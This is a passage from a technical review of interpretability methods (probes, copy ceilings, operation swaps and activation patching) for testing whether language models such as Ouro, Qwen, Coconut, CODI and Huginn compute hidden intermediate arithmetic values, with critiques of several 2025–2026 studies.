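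The digit is hard to read because changing it changes the state very little. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Merin also replaced the digit with random words. These changed the state more, along directions that carried just as much other information, and a standard probe read them with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent, at least when the probe is tested on new wording. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, a standard probe decoded both numbers almost perfectly.

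A successful probe is ambiguous for a different reason. The minimal-pair probe read the irrelevant number and the colour word mentioned earlier as easily as the numbers that mattered, although changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of Ouro-1.4B's answer in at most 2.6 percent of families. If a model carries irrelevant details like these, it presumably carries the inputs 4 and 17 too, and a probe for 21 may be reading those instead of a computed 21.

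A probe may also be reading a mixture of the inputs. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that 89 percent of 1,620 candidate readouts in arithmetic worked, and that the directions for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would predict. They overlap partly because related concepts depend on the same digits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Marks that probes can often detect whether exactly one of two features is present. Separate copies of the two features aren't enough for this, but a probe's success doesn't mean that the model uses the combination.

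### What copies alone could predict

The copy ceiling is the accuracy that a probe would reach if the state held nothing but copies. To measure it, Merin trains the same kind of probe on bare codes for the input digits, each a row of zeros with a single one to mark the digit. Then

excess = accuracy on the model's state − accuracy on the digit codes

This would be useless for an ordinary sum, because a linear probe can add copies of the inputs by itself, so the ceiling would be 100 percent. Merin therefore asks for the last digit of the sum or, in most of the tests, its remainder after division by 5, which is 2 for 4 + 3.

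Copies don't give a linear probe the remainder so easily. From copies of a and b, it can only give each remainder k a score of the form

s(k) = f(k, a) + g(k, b)

where one part depends on a and the other on b. Let a and b each run from 0 to 4, and add up the scores of the correct remainder over all 25 pairs. Then do the same for the remainder that is one too high. The totals are equal, because for each k both of them include every value of a once and every value of b once. The probe can't favour the right remainder on average, and if all pairs are equally common, standard training leaves it at chance. In one test on bare additions, the copy ceiling for the last digit of the sum was indeed 0.10.

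Using remainders after division by 5 has another advantage over using last digits. Since a + b and a − b are always both odd or both even, a state that encodes the last digit of one also encodes whether the other is odd or even. Their remainders after division by 5 are not linked in this way.

The copy ceiling has a forerunner in *Conditional probing* (2021), which gives one probe the baseline information, gives another the baseline and the state, and measures the gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point, the best score possible from the full input:

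share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is what simple inputs already predict, so despite its name it serves the same purpose as Merin's copy ceiling. In one of Garg's experiments, small transformers learned to pool the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered was 78 percent before and 82 percent after, so the lower score did not indicate a worse representation. Garg also re-examined four influential claims about language models, including that they represent geography and the truth of statements. Some held up against a floor computed from the text, but the text largely explained others.

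An excess over the copy ceiling shows that the state combines the two digits somehow. It doesn't show that the model added them.

### Swapping plus for minus

A generic mixture of a and b can make a − b as easy to decode as a + b. If the model computes the first step, a + b should be easier to decode when the problem calls for addition, and a − b when it calls for subtraction. Merin therefore writes problems in pairs that differ only in the operation, such as "gave her 3 more stickers" and "took 3 of her stickers".

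The next step is to remove from the state everything that a alone or b alone can predict. Let S(y) be the share of the remaining variance that a label y explains, meaning how much of the variation disappears if you replace each state by the average for its label. Then

D(plus) = S(a + b) − S(a − b), measured on plus problems
D(minus) = S(a − b) − S(a + b), measured on minus problems
I = (D(plus) + D(minus)) / 2

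Here is a made-up case with four problems and a single leftover number from the state:

| a, b | Remainder of a + b | Remainder of a − b | Leftover number, plus version | Leftover number, minus version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | −3 | −3 |

In the plus version, the leftover numbers have a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Grouping them by the remainder of a + b gives averages of 2 and −2, which account for a variance of 4, so S(a + b) is 80 percent. Grouping by a − b gives averages of 1 and −1, so S(a − b) is 20 percent and D(plus) is 0.6. In the minus version, S(a − b) is 80 percent and S(a + b) is 20 percent, so D(minus) is also 0.6, and I is therefore 0.6.

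Now suppose that the model only mixes its inputs and the minus column is the same as the plus column. D(plus) is still 0.6, but D(minus) is −0.6 and I is zero. A fixed preference for sums or differences always cancels in this way. (A real test needs each digit to appear with many partners, or there would be no way to remove the copies first.)

### How large a difference counts

I is rarely exactly zero in practice, so the test needs a threshold. Merin compares I with N, the average share explained by the label that the problem calls for:

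N = (S(a + b) on plus problems + S(a − b) on minus problems) / 2

In the made-up case N is 0.8 and I/N is 0.75.

To measure how large I/N can get without the computed value, Merin built 420 sets of artificial states. Each contained copies of the inputs and one kind of generic mixture, such as the output of a random network, but no term for the value under test. The largest I/N among them was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to set a threshold of 0.30. To pass, a value must reach this threshold, D(plus) and D(minus) must both be positive, and the confidence interval for I must lie above zero. None of 420 further artificial sets passed. This suggests that the test rarely mistakes copies or mixtures for a computed value, as long as real models mix their inputs in roughly the same ways as the artificial sets.

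### Editing a value without its copies

Neither the ceiling nor the swap can show that the model uses the value. For that, Merin extends the earlier replacement of one direction to several, with a partner problem as the donor:

h(patched) = h + P(h(donor) − h)

Merin first removes from the value's directions whatever they share with the copied inputs, and also removes the answer's directions where the answer could interfere. P then keeps only the difference that lies along the value's remaining directions. Replacing the state along random directions shows how often the output changes by accident, and replacing the whole state shows whether anything at that place could change the output.

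Removing the copies makes a large difference to the evidence for a computed value. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a short problem in which b was the sum or difference of two digits, and then wrote b. Merin edited the state at the end of b's equation. Replacing b's directions made the model write the partner's b in 30 percent of pairs, but in only 2 percent once the copied digit was removed from those directions. Replacing the copied digit's directions alone did so in 96 percent. On its own, the 30 percent result would look like decent evidence that the model had computed b early.

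### Trying the tests on known cases

Just before a model writes a number, it must have that number in some form. Merin used this fact to check the operation swap on prompts where Qwen2.5-7B writes "b = 5, a = 6". The first version, which compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, failed the check because it did not find that the state followed the operation one token before the model wrote b.

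The cause was saturation. At this token, probes could read even random functions of the two digits. If a + b and a − b both score close to 100 percent, their accuracies can't differ by much, whatever the model is doing. The shares of variance still differed, so Merin switched to those and set the new rule before trying it on new cases. It passed for a in Qwen2.5-7B (I/N = 0.65) and for b in Mistral-7B (0.48). Mistral replaced a smaller Qwen model, which had narrowly missed the accuracy required for the second case.

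The revised swap gave an unclear result three tokens before the model wrote b, even though the model was about to produce that number. An unclear result some tokens before the model writes a value therefore doesn't show that the value is absent.

The intervention did well on numbers that the model was about to write or had just written, but that is close to guaranteed. The city question is a better test, because the model uses the country without ever writing it. As described earlier, it does so at the city's last token but not at the prompt's last token, where a decoder can still read the country. Merin replaced only the country's directions, on 1,038 cities in 25 countries:

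| What Merin replaced | Answers that became the other capital, at the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| The country, with copies of the city's name removed | 79% | 0% |
| Copies of the city's name | 0% | 0% |
| The whole state | 85% | 0% |

The intervention had an effect at the place where the model was using the country, and none at the place where a readout is just as successful. This was a fairly easy case, because the tokens of "Lyon" have little in common with the model's code for France, so removing the copies took away only 1 percent of the country's directions. A sum would be a harder case because it has much more in common with its own digits.

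Merin therefore also trained five small transformers on a puzzle with a hidden intermediate value that the model uses eight tokens after forming it. The intervention detected the value in all five, and gave no false alarms in five others trained on a puzzle that didn't need it. The operation swap was less discriminating. A positive swap suggests that the value is present, but only the intervention can show that the model uses it. In the first five models, the swap gave a positive result at every position tested, including tokens where the value was readable but unused. It also gave a false positive on one of 270 new artificial sets that didn't contain such a value.

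### A hidden sum in a looped model

Ouro-1.4B runs its layers up to four times before producing each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced it, reports that Ouro models perform as well as models several times their size, and attributes this to manipulating knowledge better, not to storing more of it. The loops might serve as a hidden chain of thought.

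Accuracy doesn't show whether Ouro computes a decoded value or only copies or mixes the inputs. Merin found that when Ouro had to answer school maths problems immediately, it got 6.5 percent right after one loop, 20 percent after two and 23 percent after four. If each loop added a step, you might expect the later loops to help more. The second loop also helps on benchmarks that involve no arithmetic.

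Merin then tested word problems of the form a + b − c. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. In the twin version the first step is a subtraction, so the answer is a − b − c. The test looked at the state just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer. After removing the copies and the answer digit, these shares of the variance remained:

| Label | Plus problems | Minus problems |
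|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| a − b | 0.004 | 0.008 |

D(plus) is 0.002 and D(minus) is 0.007, so I is 0.0045. N is 0.007, so I/N is about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded values). That is well above the threshold, and the state does follow the operation. But the effect is less than 1 percent of the remaining variance, and random functions of the inputs explain about 0.001 of it.

Part of the signal might come from carrying and borrowing, which affect the tens digit and depend on whether the problem adds or subtracts. When Merin removed those as well, I/N was 0.57 against a recalibrated bar of 0.25, but the lead of a + b over a − b on plus problems shrank to 0.001, so the result held only narrowly.

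A probe can't distinguish a computed a + b from the answer with c added back, so Merin looked for a + b at the end of the sentence that gives b, before c appears. The result was unclear, although the test would probably have detected a running total as strong as the later signal. Replacing the whole state at the end of that sentence hardly ever changed the answer, while replacing b's own token changed it in 91 percent of pairs. Ouro seems to take b from the number's own token, which is some evidence against a running total stored at the end of the sentence.

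It is also unclear whether the model uses a + b. Replacing the directions for a + b at the end of each of the first three loops changed the final digit to the partner's in about 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for random directions and 91 percent for the answer's directions. Merin had also planned to compare a + b with a − b, and by that rule a + b was "not used". But in the small transformers, this comparison was weak even when the model did use the value. With only random directions for comparison, 4 percent is too high to dismiss, but not high enough to conclude that the model uses a + b.

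*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) cites work in which a Jacobian lens fitted to Ouro failed at the boundaries between loops.

### Are sub-answers ready before the chain of thought?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied whether models that write out their reasoning have already solved the problem beforehand. If so, the written steps would be an explanation after the fact. They used small puzzles such as

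A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

The model copies out the equations, writes B = 5 and ends with A = 6. A separate linear probe was trained for every token, layer and variable, and a value counted as derived where its probe exceeded 90 percent accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, before the chain of thought began, the best probes read B correctly 50.5 percent of the time and A 17.9 percent. During the chain, accuracy on both rose to nearly 100 percent, and eight other models showed a similar pattern.

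Kudo and colleagues also replaced the model's states in blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. Replacing states in the chain often changed the final answer, but replacing states in the original question had little effect. They concluded that the model works out its sub-answers as it writes, and that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation.

The first half of this argument treats a probe's failure as evidence that a value is absent, but results from minimal pairs cast doubt on that inference. Merin ran the same kind of probe on one of the digits printed in the question. At the last token of the prompt, the probe scored 0.59, so the 90 percent rule would count the digit as absent there, although minimal pairs read it perfectly.

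Merin then applied the full set of tests to Qwen2.5-7B. When the model used a chain of thought, the tests did not settle whether it had computed B before writing the chain. The states before the chain combined the two digits of B's equation in a way that copies of the digits could not explain, but the operation swap gave an unclear result. The chain also restates B's equation, so the model can compute B from that text whether or not it had done so earlier.

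Puzzles that the model had to answer without a chain were more informative. The model got 69 percent of them right. A probe for B scored up to 0.58 at the last token of the question and 0.74 just before the answer, which might suggest that B was ready early. Targeted edits were of little help because removing the copies and the answer left only 35 to 54 percent of B's directions, and in the small transformers a similar edit that kept about a third of a value's directions could miss a value the model was using.

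The solution was to replace whole states at several tokens at once, in pairs of problems like these:

| | Equations | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Partner | A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

Both problems have the answer 6. If the model carries B forward to the answer as a separate value, and Merin swaps in the partner's states along the way, the model should combine its own 1 with the partner's 4 and answer 5. An answer of 5 would be hard to explain any other way, because neither problem has that answer.

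Merin replaced the states after every layer at all five tokens between the end of B's equation and the token just before the answer. Over two sets of 1,000 pairs, the model gave the predicted answer for 0.3 and 0.2 percent of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the one digit token that differed between the equations, the model gave the predicted answer for 90 and 88 percent. The model evidently did not carry B by itself through those five tokens.

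The model could also have used a value of B stored at the end of B's own equation, which lies outside the five. In pairs that had the same digit at that place, replacing the state there produced the predicted answer in 6 percent of cases, so this route is weak at best. The model seems mostly to go back to the digits themselves in late layers. Replacing the state at a digit's token still had a strong effect after layer 22 of 28 but almost none after layer 23. The model could then be adding the digits in the last few layers, or looking up an answer for all three together.

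These results are consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about sub-answers, and they show why a probe was the wrong tool. The probe scored 0.58 for B at a token that contributed almost nothing to the answer.

Kudo and colleagues had also suggested that when the model gets a puzzle wrong, it probably doesn't represent the sub-answer either. In the re-test, the probe at first scored slightly higher on puzzles the model got wrong (0.77) than on those it got right (0.73). But two thirds of the wrong answers came from puzzles with two subtractions, where B is easiest to read. When Merin compared puzzles of the same type, the probe did about four points worse on wrong answers, a difference small enough to be chance. Siegler's averages over mixed strategies had misled researchers in the same way.

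### The unresolved 8 percent

A pair of problems with the same answer can't reveal whether the model carries a finished answer forward, because swapping one 6 for another changes nothing. Merin therefore ran the test again with pairs that share the first number but have different answers, such as A = 1 + B with B = 3 + 2 or B = 3 + 1. Here a hit means that the model gives the partner's answer, 5 instead of 6:

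| What Merin replaced | Pairs that differ in the first digit of B's equation | In the second digit |
|---|---|---|
| All five tokens | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| The digit that differs | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Only "=" | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| The other four tokens | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Before the experiment, Merin decided to count 10 percent or more as evidence that the tokens carry something the answer needs, and an upper confidence limit below 2 percent as evidence that they don't. The observed 8 percent is between these thresholds but clearly above zero, so some information gets through on a minority of problems.

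Most of it passes through the "=" right before the answer position, and only from around layer 20. The "=" might carry the finished answer, computed slightly early. But because the two problems share their first number, it might instead carry B together with that number, or copies of all the digits, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The "=" is also part of the line that the model is completing ("A ="), so if that line counts as output, it could still be said that the model derived nothing while reading the question. Merin mapped the individual tokens only after seeing the 8 percent, so their shares need a new test.

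### How far the results reach

The work on copied digits covers four models, but the tests for computed values cover mainly Ouro-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small by current standards. Each was tested on one kind of two-step arithmetic. The immediate-answer puzzles used single digits, and those used for swapping whole states had no first sum above 7 and included only problems that the model answered correctly. With so few combinations, a model could have memorised many of the answers. It could not memorise the answers to sums like (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in general, and for those it may well carry a first result forward, as the edits to Claude Opus 4.5 suggest. Merin re-tested one of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues studied, on one of their five levels of difficulty.

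Only one unwritten value in a pretrained model passed the operation swap. It was in Ouro, and Merin had not checked the swap in a looped model like Ouro. The edits could also have missed a value that the model stores at another token or along directions they did not replace.

Merin fixed most of the rules in advance and reports where they failed, which makes its positive results easier to trust. It also marks many results "unclear", and the small transformers show that a value the model uses but represents faintly could easily be among them. For someone who has decoded 21 from 4 + 17, the easiest of these checks to run are the copy ceiling and a twin problem, 4 − 17, because neither requires changing the model's state. If a readout returns 21 equally well for both problems, it is probably not showing a step.

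## What the tests show in models trained to reason without words

Most of the models described so far learned to reason in text, and researchers then made them answer without writing out their reasoning. The training methods Coconut and CODI move the reasoning into vectors. Both give the model a fixed number of extra places to store intermediate results, so researchers know where to look for them.

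### What counts as a step

A model that writes a chain of thought takes each new token as its next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the final vector straight back in:

input(k + 1) = h(final, k)

Here h(final, k) is the vector that leaves the last layer at position k. CODI does the same but first passes the vector through a small trained network. These vectors are called thought vectors, and the model produces a fixed number of them, usually six, before switching back to text to answer. Unlike filler tokens, thought vectors lengthen the longest possible chain of computation, because each goes through every layer before the next one starts.

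Coconut and CODI both rely on written solutions during training, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and gradually replaces them with thought vectors. CODI trains one model both to write out the steps and to use thought vectors, and pushes its internal states in the two modes to be similar at a key token. So we should expect some resemblance between thought vectors and written steps.

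Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, is a looped model like Ouro and has no thought vectors. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as eight layers, of which two run once at the start, four repeat, and two run once at the end. With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 68 when r is 16.

A step usually means one thought vector in Coconut and CODI, and one loop in Huginn. Neither has to correspond to a step in the arithmetic. A model with six thought vectors and two sums to compute might leave four of the vectors unused, or compute both sums in one vector.

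### Thought vectors that the model doesn't need

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B with both methods, using three sets of problems. GSM8k-Aug consists of school maths word problems, while PrOntoQA and ProsQA require deductions about invented categories. For example, if Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus, then Tom is a zhorpus. Before decoding anything, the researchers cut the thought vectors off early to check whether the models needed them.

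On the two logic sets, the models almost always gave their usual answer with no thought vectors. Replacing each thought vector with the average for its position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On the word problems, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 6 to 32 points.

This casts doubt on an earlier interpretation of Coconut. Its developers had decoded several candidate categories from its thought vectors on ProsQA and suggested that the model explores several paths at once. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the leading candidate was already the final answer. The decoder may have recovered an answer the model had reached while reading the question.

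Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models to answer in three ways: directly, after written reasoning, or after reasoning with thought vectors. All three modes therefore had the same training. On the logic problems, direct answers scored within 0.4 points of answers with thought vectors. On the word problems, answers with thought vectors scored from 2.4 points below to 5.9 points above direct answers, and written reasoning scored higher than thought vectors in every model. A model trained only with thought vectors may come to depend on them for word problems, while one also trained to answer directly may learn to solve the problems without them.

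### Reading the arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on an earlier patching study of CODI that used three-step word problems. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third thought vector and 16 at the fifth. Such values were easy to read even when the model gave the wrong answer.

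The researchers then replaced individual thought vectors with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but it fell when they had different values and the replaced vector was the third or fifth. Replacing the fifth vector with an average from problems with a different value also made the model give the answer implied by that value much more often than replacing it with a random vector did. Averaging helps control for copied inputs, because a sum of 8 can come from 3 + 5 or from 6 + 2. It doesn't remove the copies completely, since problems with larger sums also tend to have larger inputs.

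Another test blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's states over many versions of it, which reduced accuracy to almost zero. Restoring the thought vectors raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally. Averaged thought vectors with the right intermediate values worked as well as the originals. This is good evidence that the model can use those values, although it evidently relies on the question for many of its answers.

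Those problems followed fixed templates. To study more varied ones, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each thought vector for a complete correct solution, with every number appearing before the result it contributes to. One question asks how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut with GPT-2, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70. When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a correct solution for 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered problems across the four models.

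It found solutions borrowed from other problems at most 8 percent of the time, even with five attempts, so it can't find just any solution in the ten tokens. But borrowed solutions are an easier baseline to beat than wrong calculations with the same numbers, such as 10 + 3 = 13 in place of 10 × 3 = 30. A mixture of the inputs might also produce those wrong calculations.

The search needs a known solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method, forward chaining, that works without one. It takes the top whole number at each thought vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each by changing a number in the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and a friend has 5 fewer, and the top number at one thought vector was 17. This could come from 22 − 5 or, because the question also contains a 10, from 5 + 22 − 10. Changing 22 to 30 doesn't distinguish the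 two, because both then give 25, but changing 5 to 8 makes the first give 14 and the second 20. In the test, 22 − 5 passed all three checks and the alternative passed one.

For Coconut with GPT-2, the method verified a full solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each calculation had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The stricter figure is more convincing because a wrong calculation can easily pass a single check. The Llama version of Coconut scored up to 49 percentage points lower. The test used 460 problems in which all the numbers were different and each number fit in one token.

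The logit lens has no weights trained on the sums, so it is unlikely to have done the subtraction itself, and copying 22 would not produce 17. Forward chaining is therefore better evidence that the model computed the value than a trained probe would be. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe say, it doesn't show that the model used the value, because changing the question changes everything that follows from it.

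Wrong answers were less likely than correct ones to come with a verified solution, by up to 62 percentage points in Coconut with GPT-2. The models may have skipped a step on those problems. Other mistakes came after the model had reached a correct intermediate result. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question asks how much she started with. The model held the correct total for the 8 weeks, 40, but answered 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it.

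It is less clear whether particular thought vectors have fixed functions. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports that CODI alternates between storing numbers in even-numbered steps and calculating in odd-numbered ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI with GPT-2 but not in Coconut, and they saw no clear alternation in CODI with Llama.

### The last step happens at the answer

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on problems in which each step depends on the one before:

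s(1) = x(1)
s(t) = remainder of s(t − 1) × x(t) + 1 after division by 50

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The final step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

In problems of this length, the logit lens could read the intermediate value at all six thought vectors. The last input went directly from the question to the position just before the answer, where the model combined it with the intermediate value. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input, restoring any thought vector from an intact run recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. So failing to find 16 in the thought vectors would not show that the model had skipped the steps.

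They also swapped states between problems with the same last input but different intermediate values. In a separate test, they stopped the answer position from reading any of the thought vectors or the markers around them except one:

| Position | Swaps that produced the other problem's answer | Accuracy when the answer could read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thought vectors | 90% | 5% |
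| Thought vector 1 | 80% | 87% |
| Thought vector 2 | 72% | 97% |
| Thought vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought vector 6 | 0% | 28% |

The third column shows that the fifth thought vector held something the model could use, though the second column alone might suggest otherwise. Swapping that vector probably fails because the answer position can still read the original value from earlier vectors. An early swap works better because the later vectors are calculated from the altered one. Both tests involve whole states, though, so copies of the first two inputs could account for some of the effect.

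In problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were usually readable. When Liang and Pan took remainders after division by a prime such as 41 instead of 50, accuracy fell sharply and those values were no longer readable. They attribute this to how much information each multiplication erases. With 50, multiplying by 25 preserves only whether the previous value was odd or even. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 give the same result for some different values, so the early steps often matter less. With a prime, no multiplier does this, so the model would have to keep track of the whole chain.

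The same pattern appeared in a task without modular arithmetic, where the researchers could set how many of the updates merged values. This supports their account of when the steps disappear, but doesn't show what the model does in place of the missing steps.

Training on written steps also seems to make the values readable. The pattern remained when Liang and Pan stopped matching the states of the two modes, but disappeared when they removed the training on written steps as well. Models that learn hidden reasoning without such training may be much harder to read.

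### Removing one thought vector at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI versions of three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, by setting one thought vector to zero and letting the model continue. On school maths problems, this changed 10 to 20 percent of answers or more in several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10 percent. The effect varied with the vector's position and was often larger in the middle.

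If each thought vector held one essential step in a chain, removing any of them should usually change the answer. The low rates of changed answers are evidence against this, but a model could also recover a lost value from the question or from another vector. Where the answer did change, the zero vector may have disrupted the computation without removing a step the model needed.

Li and colleagues also measured how removing one thought vector changed the prediction of the correct answer at each later vector. When models wrote out their reasoning, removing a step usually had the strongest effect on the next step. With thought vectors, the strongest effect was often further ahead, and in Coconut, removing an early vector frequently affected the last vector most.

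A model can solve a problem in steps and still show skipping. In the puzzle question, the 30 minutes spent on crosswords don't affect the 40 spent on sudokus, and both go directly into the total. However, written solutions to the same problems looked much more like chains, so thought vectors probably pass information along differently from written steps. The measure tracks only the final answer, so it can't show which intermediate value moved.

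The results also depended on the readout. Li and colleagues selected yes-or-no questions on which a model gave different answers in repeated runs, then estimated its support for each answer at every thought vector. One readout showed a strong preference from early on, while the other showed support for both answers until a drop at the last vector.

### Huginn through two lenses

Lu and colleagues found a more extreme case of this problem in Huginn. They compared the logit lens with a coda lens, which first passes the state through the model's two final layers. After the fourth repeated layer, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" for an arithmetic problem, while the coda lens returned digits from the same state. After the first repeated layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "clarification".

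A researcher who picked one lens and one layer in advance could have concluded that Huginn represents numbers throughout its loops or hardly at all, depending on the choice. A lens may also fail on states it was not fitted to. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, a forum post, reports that a tuned lens trained on CODI's thought vectors did not work on other activations.

Lu and colleagues looked for separate steps at the layer where each lens worked best. They used 67 problems like 2 × 3 + 1 that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate value and answer were different single digits. If the model first computed 6 and then 7, the 6 should have risen in the rankings before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate value overtook the answer in most problems. This might mean that the model revised the answer using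 the intermediate value, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

This is fairly weak evidence against hidden steps. Both digits may have risen only because the model was about to write a number, as may have happened when 21, 42 and 49 rose together in Claude Opus 4.5. No intervention tested whether the model used the 6. Huginn also answered only 19 percent of the full set of arithmetic problems correctly, so there may have been little hidden reasoning to find.

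Huginn's accuracy on harder problems supports the same conclusion. Without written reasoning, it solved 3.1 percent of school maths problems with 4 loops and 4.9 percent with 32, and further loops didn't help. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solved at least 25 percent.

### When similarity is taken for faithfulness

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach a much stronger conclusion about Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They call thought vectors "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process", mainly because the vectors resemble the states of a model that writes out its steps.

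One of their measures, centred kernel alignment, compares how two sets of states arrange the same problems:

CKA = ‖ZᵀC‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ × ‖CᵀC‖)

Each row of Z comes from the thought vectors for one problem, and the same row of C is the state at the end of the matching written step. Both tables have their averages subtracted. The double bars mean the overall size of a table, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The score is 1 if the arrangements of the rows in Z and C differ only by rotation, reflection and scale.

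Chang and colleagues also trained a linear map to turn thought vectors into the states of written steps. The map raised the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, by 0.61 over the unchanged thought vectors. When they applied the logit lens, its top token matched the written step with an accuracy of 0.38.

These measurements make it unlikely that thought vectors are unrelated to the written steps. The vectors could still be just copies or mixtures of the inputs, because both sets of states come from reading the same question. Two problems with similar numbers may lie close together in both sets even if the model has calculated nothing in its thought vectors.

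The linear map could also do the calculation itself, as a linear probe can. Given only copies of 4 and 17, it could add them and match the state of the written step perfectly. The logit lens isn't trained to match the written step, but the model could have copied two of the numbers in a step like "4 + 17 = 21" from the question.

Chang and colleagues then changed the thought vectors and counted how often the answer changed:

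| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed all the thought vectors | 10.7% |
| Removed all except the first | 8.7% |
| Turned an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Moved an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Inserted the thought vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Inserted the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

The edits to an early vector show that thought vectors have some influence, but not that they contain steps. The researchers chose the direction of the edits for its effect on the answer, and such a direction could exist for almost any vector that feeds into the output.

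The other results count against the conclusion. Nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without any thought vectors, so the models seem to have had a shortcut from the question to the answer on most problems. If the vectors contained a full line of reasoning that the model relied on, inserting one problem's vectors into a second problem should often have changed the answer to the second. Chang and colleagues emphasise that the output shifted towards the first problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for written reasoning. But if any rise in that answer's probability counts as a shift, however small, chance alone would produce a shift in about 50 percent of cases.

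They cite as further support that adjusting thought vectors improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, but an adjustment can help even if the vectors encode no steps. The accuracies they list for choosing the settings are identical to the test results for the same model, so choosing the settings this way may have inflated some of the gains.

### The studies side by side

None of these studies compared each sum with a difference of the same inputs, as Merin did. They also didn't test whether a wrong readout predicts the wrong answer in individual runs. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, presumably far fewer than OpenAI's Astra.

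| Study | Model and task | Decoder | Timing evidence | Error evidence | Intervention | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patching study of CODI | CODI; three-step word problems | Logit lens | Values appear at the third and fifth thought vectors | Values often readable when the answer is wrong | Replaced vectors with averages from other problems | The model uses the intermediate values on some problems |
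| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut and CODI; word problems and logic | Logit lens with a search for solutions | Numbers appear before the results they lead to | Full solutions are rarer when the answer is wrong | Cut off or averaged thought vectors; changed numbers in the question | Many readouts follow the expected calculation; the logic answers don't need the thought vectors |
| Liang and Pan | Small CODI model; chained multiplication | Logit lens and linear probes | Intermediate value forms early; last step happens at the answer | None | Restored and swapped states; blocked attention | On short problems, early thought vectors carry information that the answer needs |
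| Li and colleagues | Coconut and CODI; maths, commonsense and yes-or-no questions | Two readouts of the answer | Effects often skip thought vectors | None | Set one thought vector to zero | The answer depends on some positions more than others |
| Lu and colleagues | Huginn; single-digit arithmetic | Logit lens and coda lens | No clear order of intermediate value and answer | None | None | These lenses give no clear sign of separate steps |
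| Chang and colleagues | Coconut and CODI; mainly maths | Similarity score, linear map and logit lens | Early vectors matter slightly more | None | Removed, adjusted and transplanted thought vectors | Thought vectors are related to the written steps and can influence the answer |

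## Combining the tests into one verdict

None of the studies of Coconut, CODI and Huginn ran every kind of test on the same decoded value. To reach a verdict on one value, such as the 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a researcher has to plan the tests together, starting from what each explanation of the readout predicts.

### What each explanation predicts

In this table, the edit changes 21 to 30 inside the model. The copy controls are the copy ceiling and a twin problem with a minus sign.

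| Explanation | Readout | Timing | Errors | Edit | Copy controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
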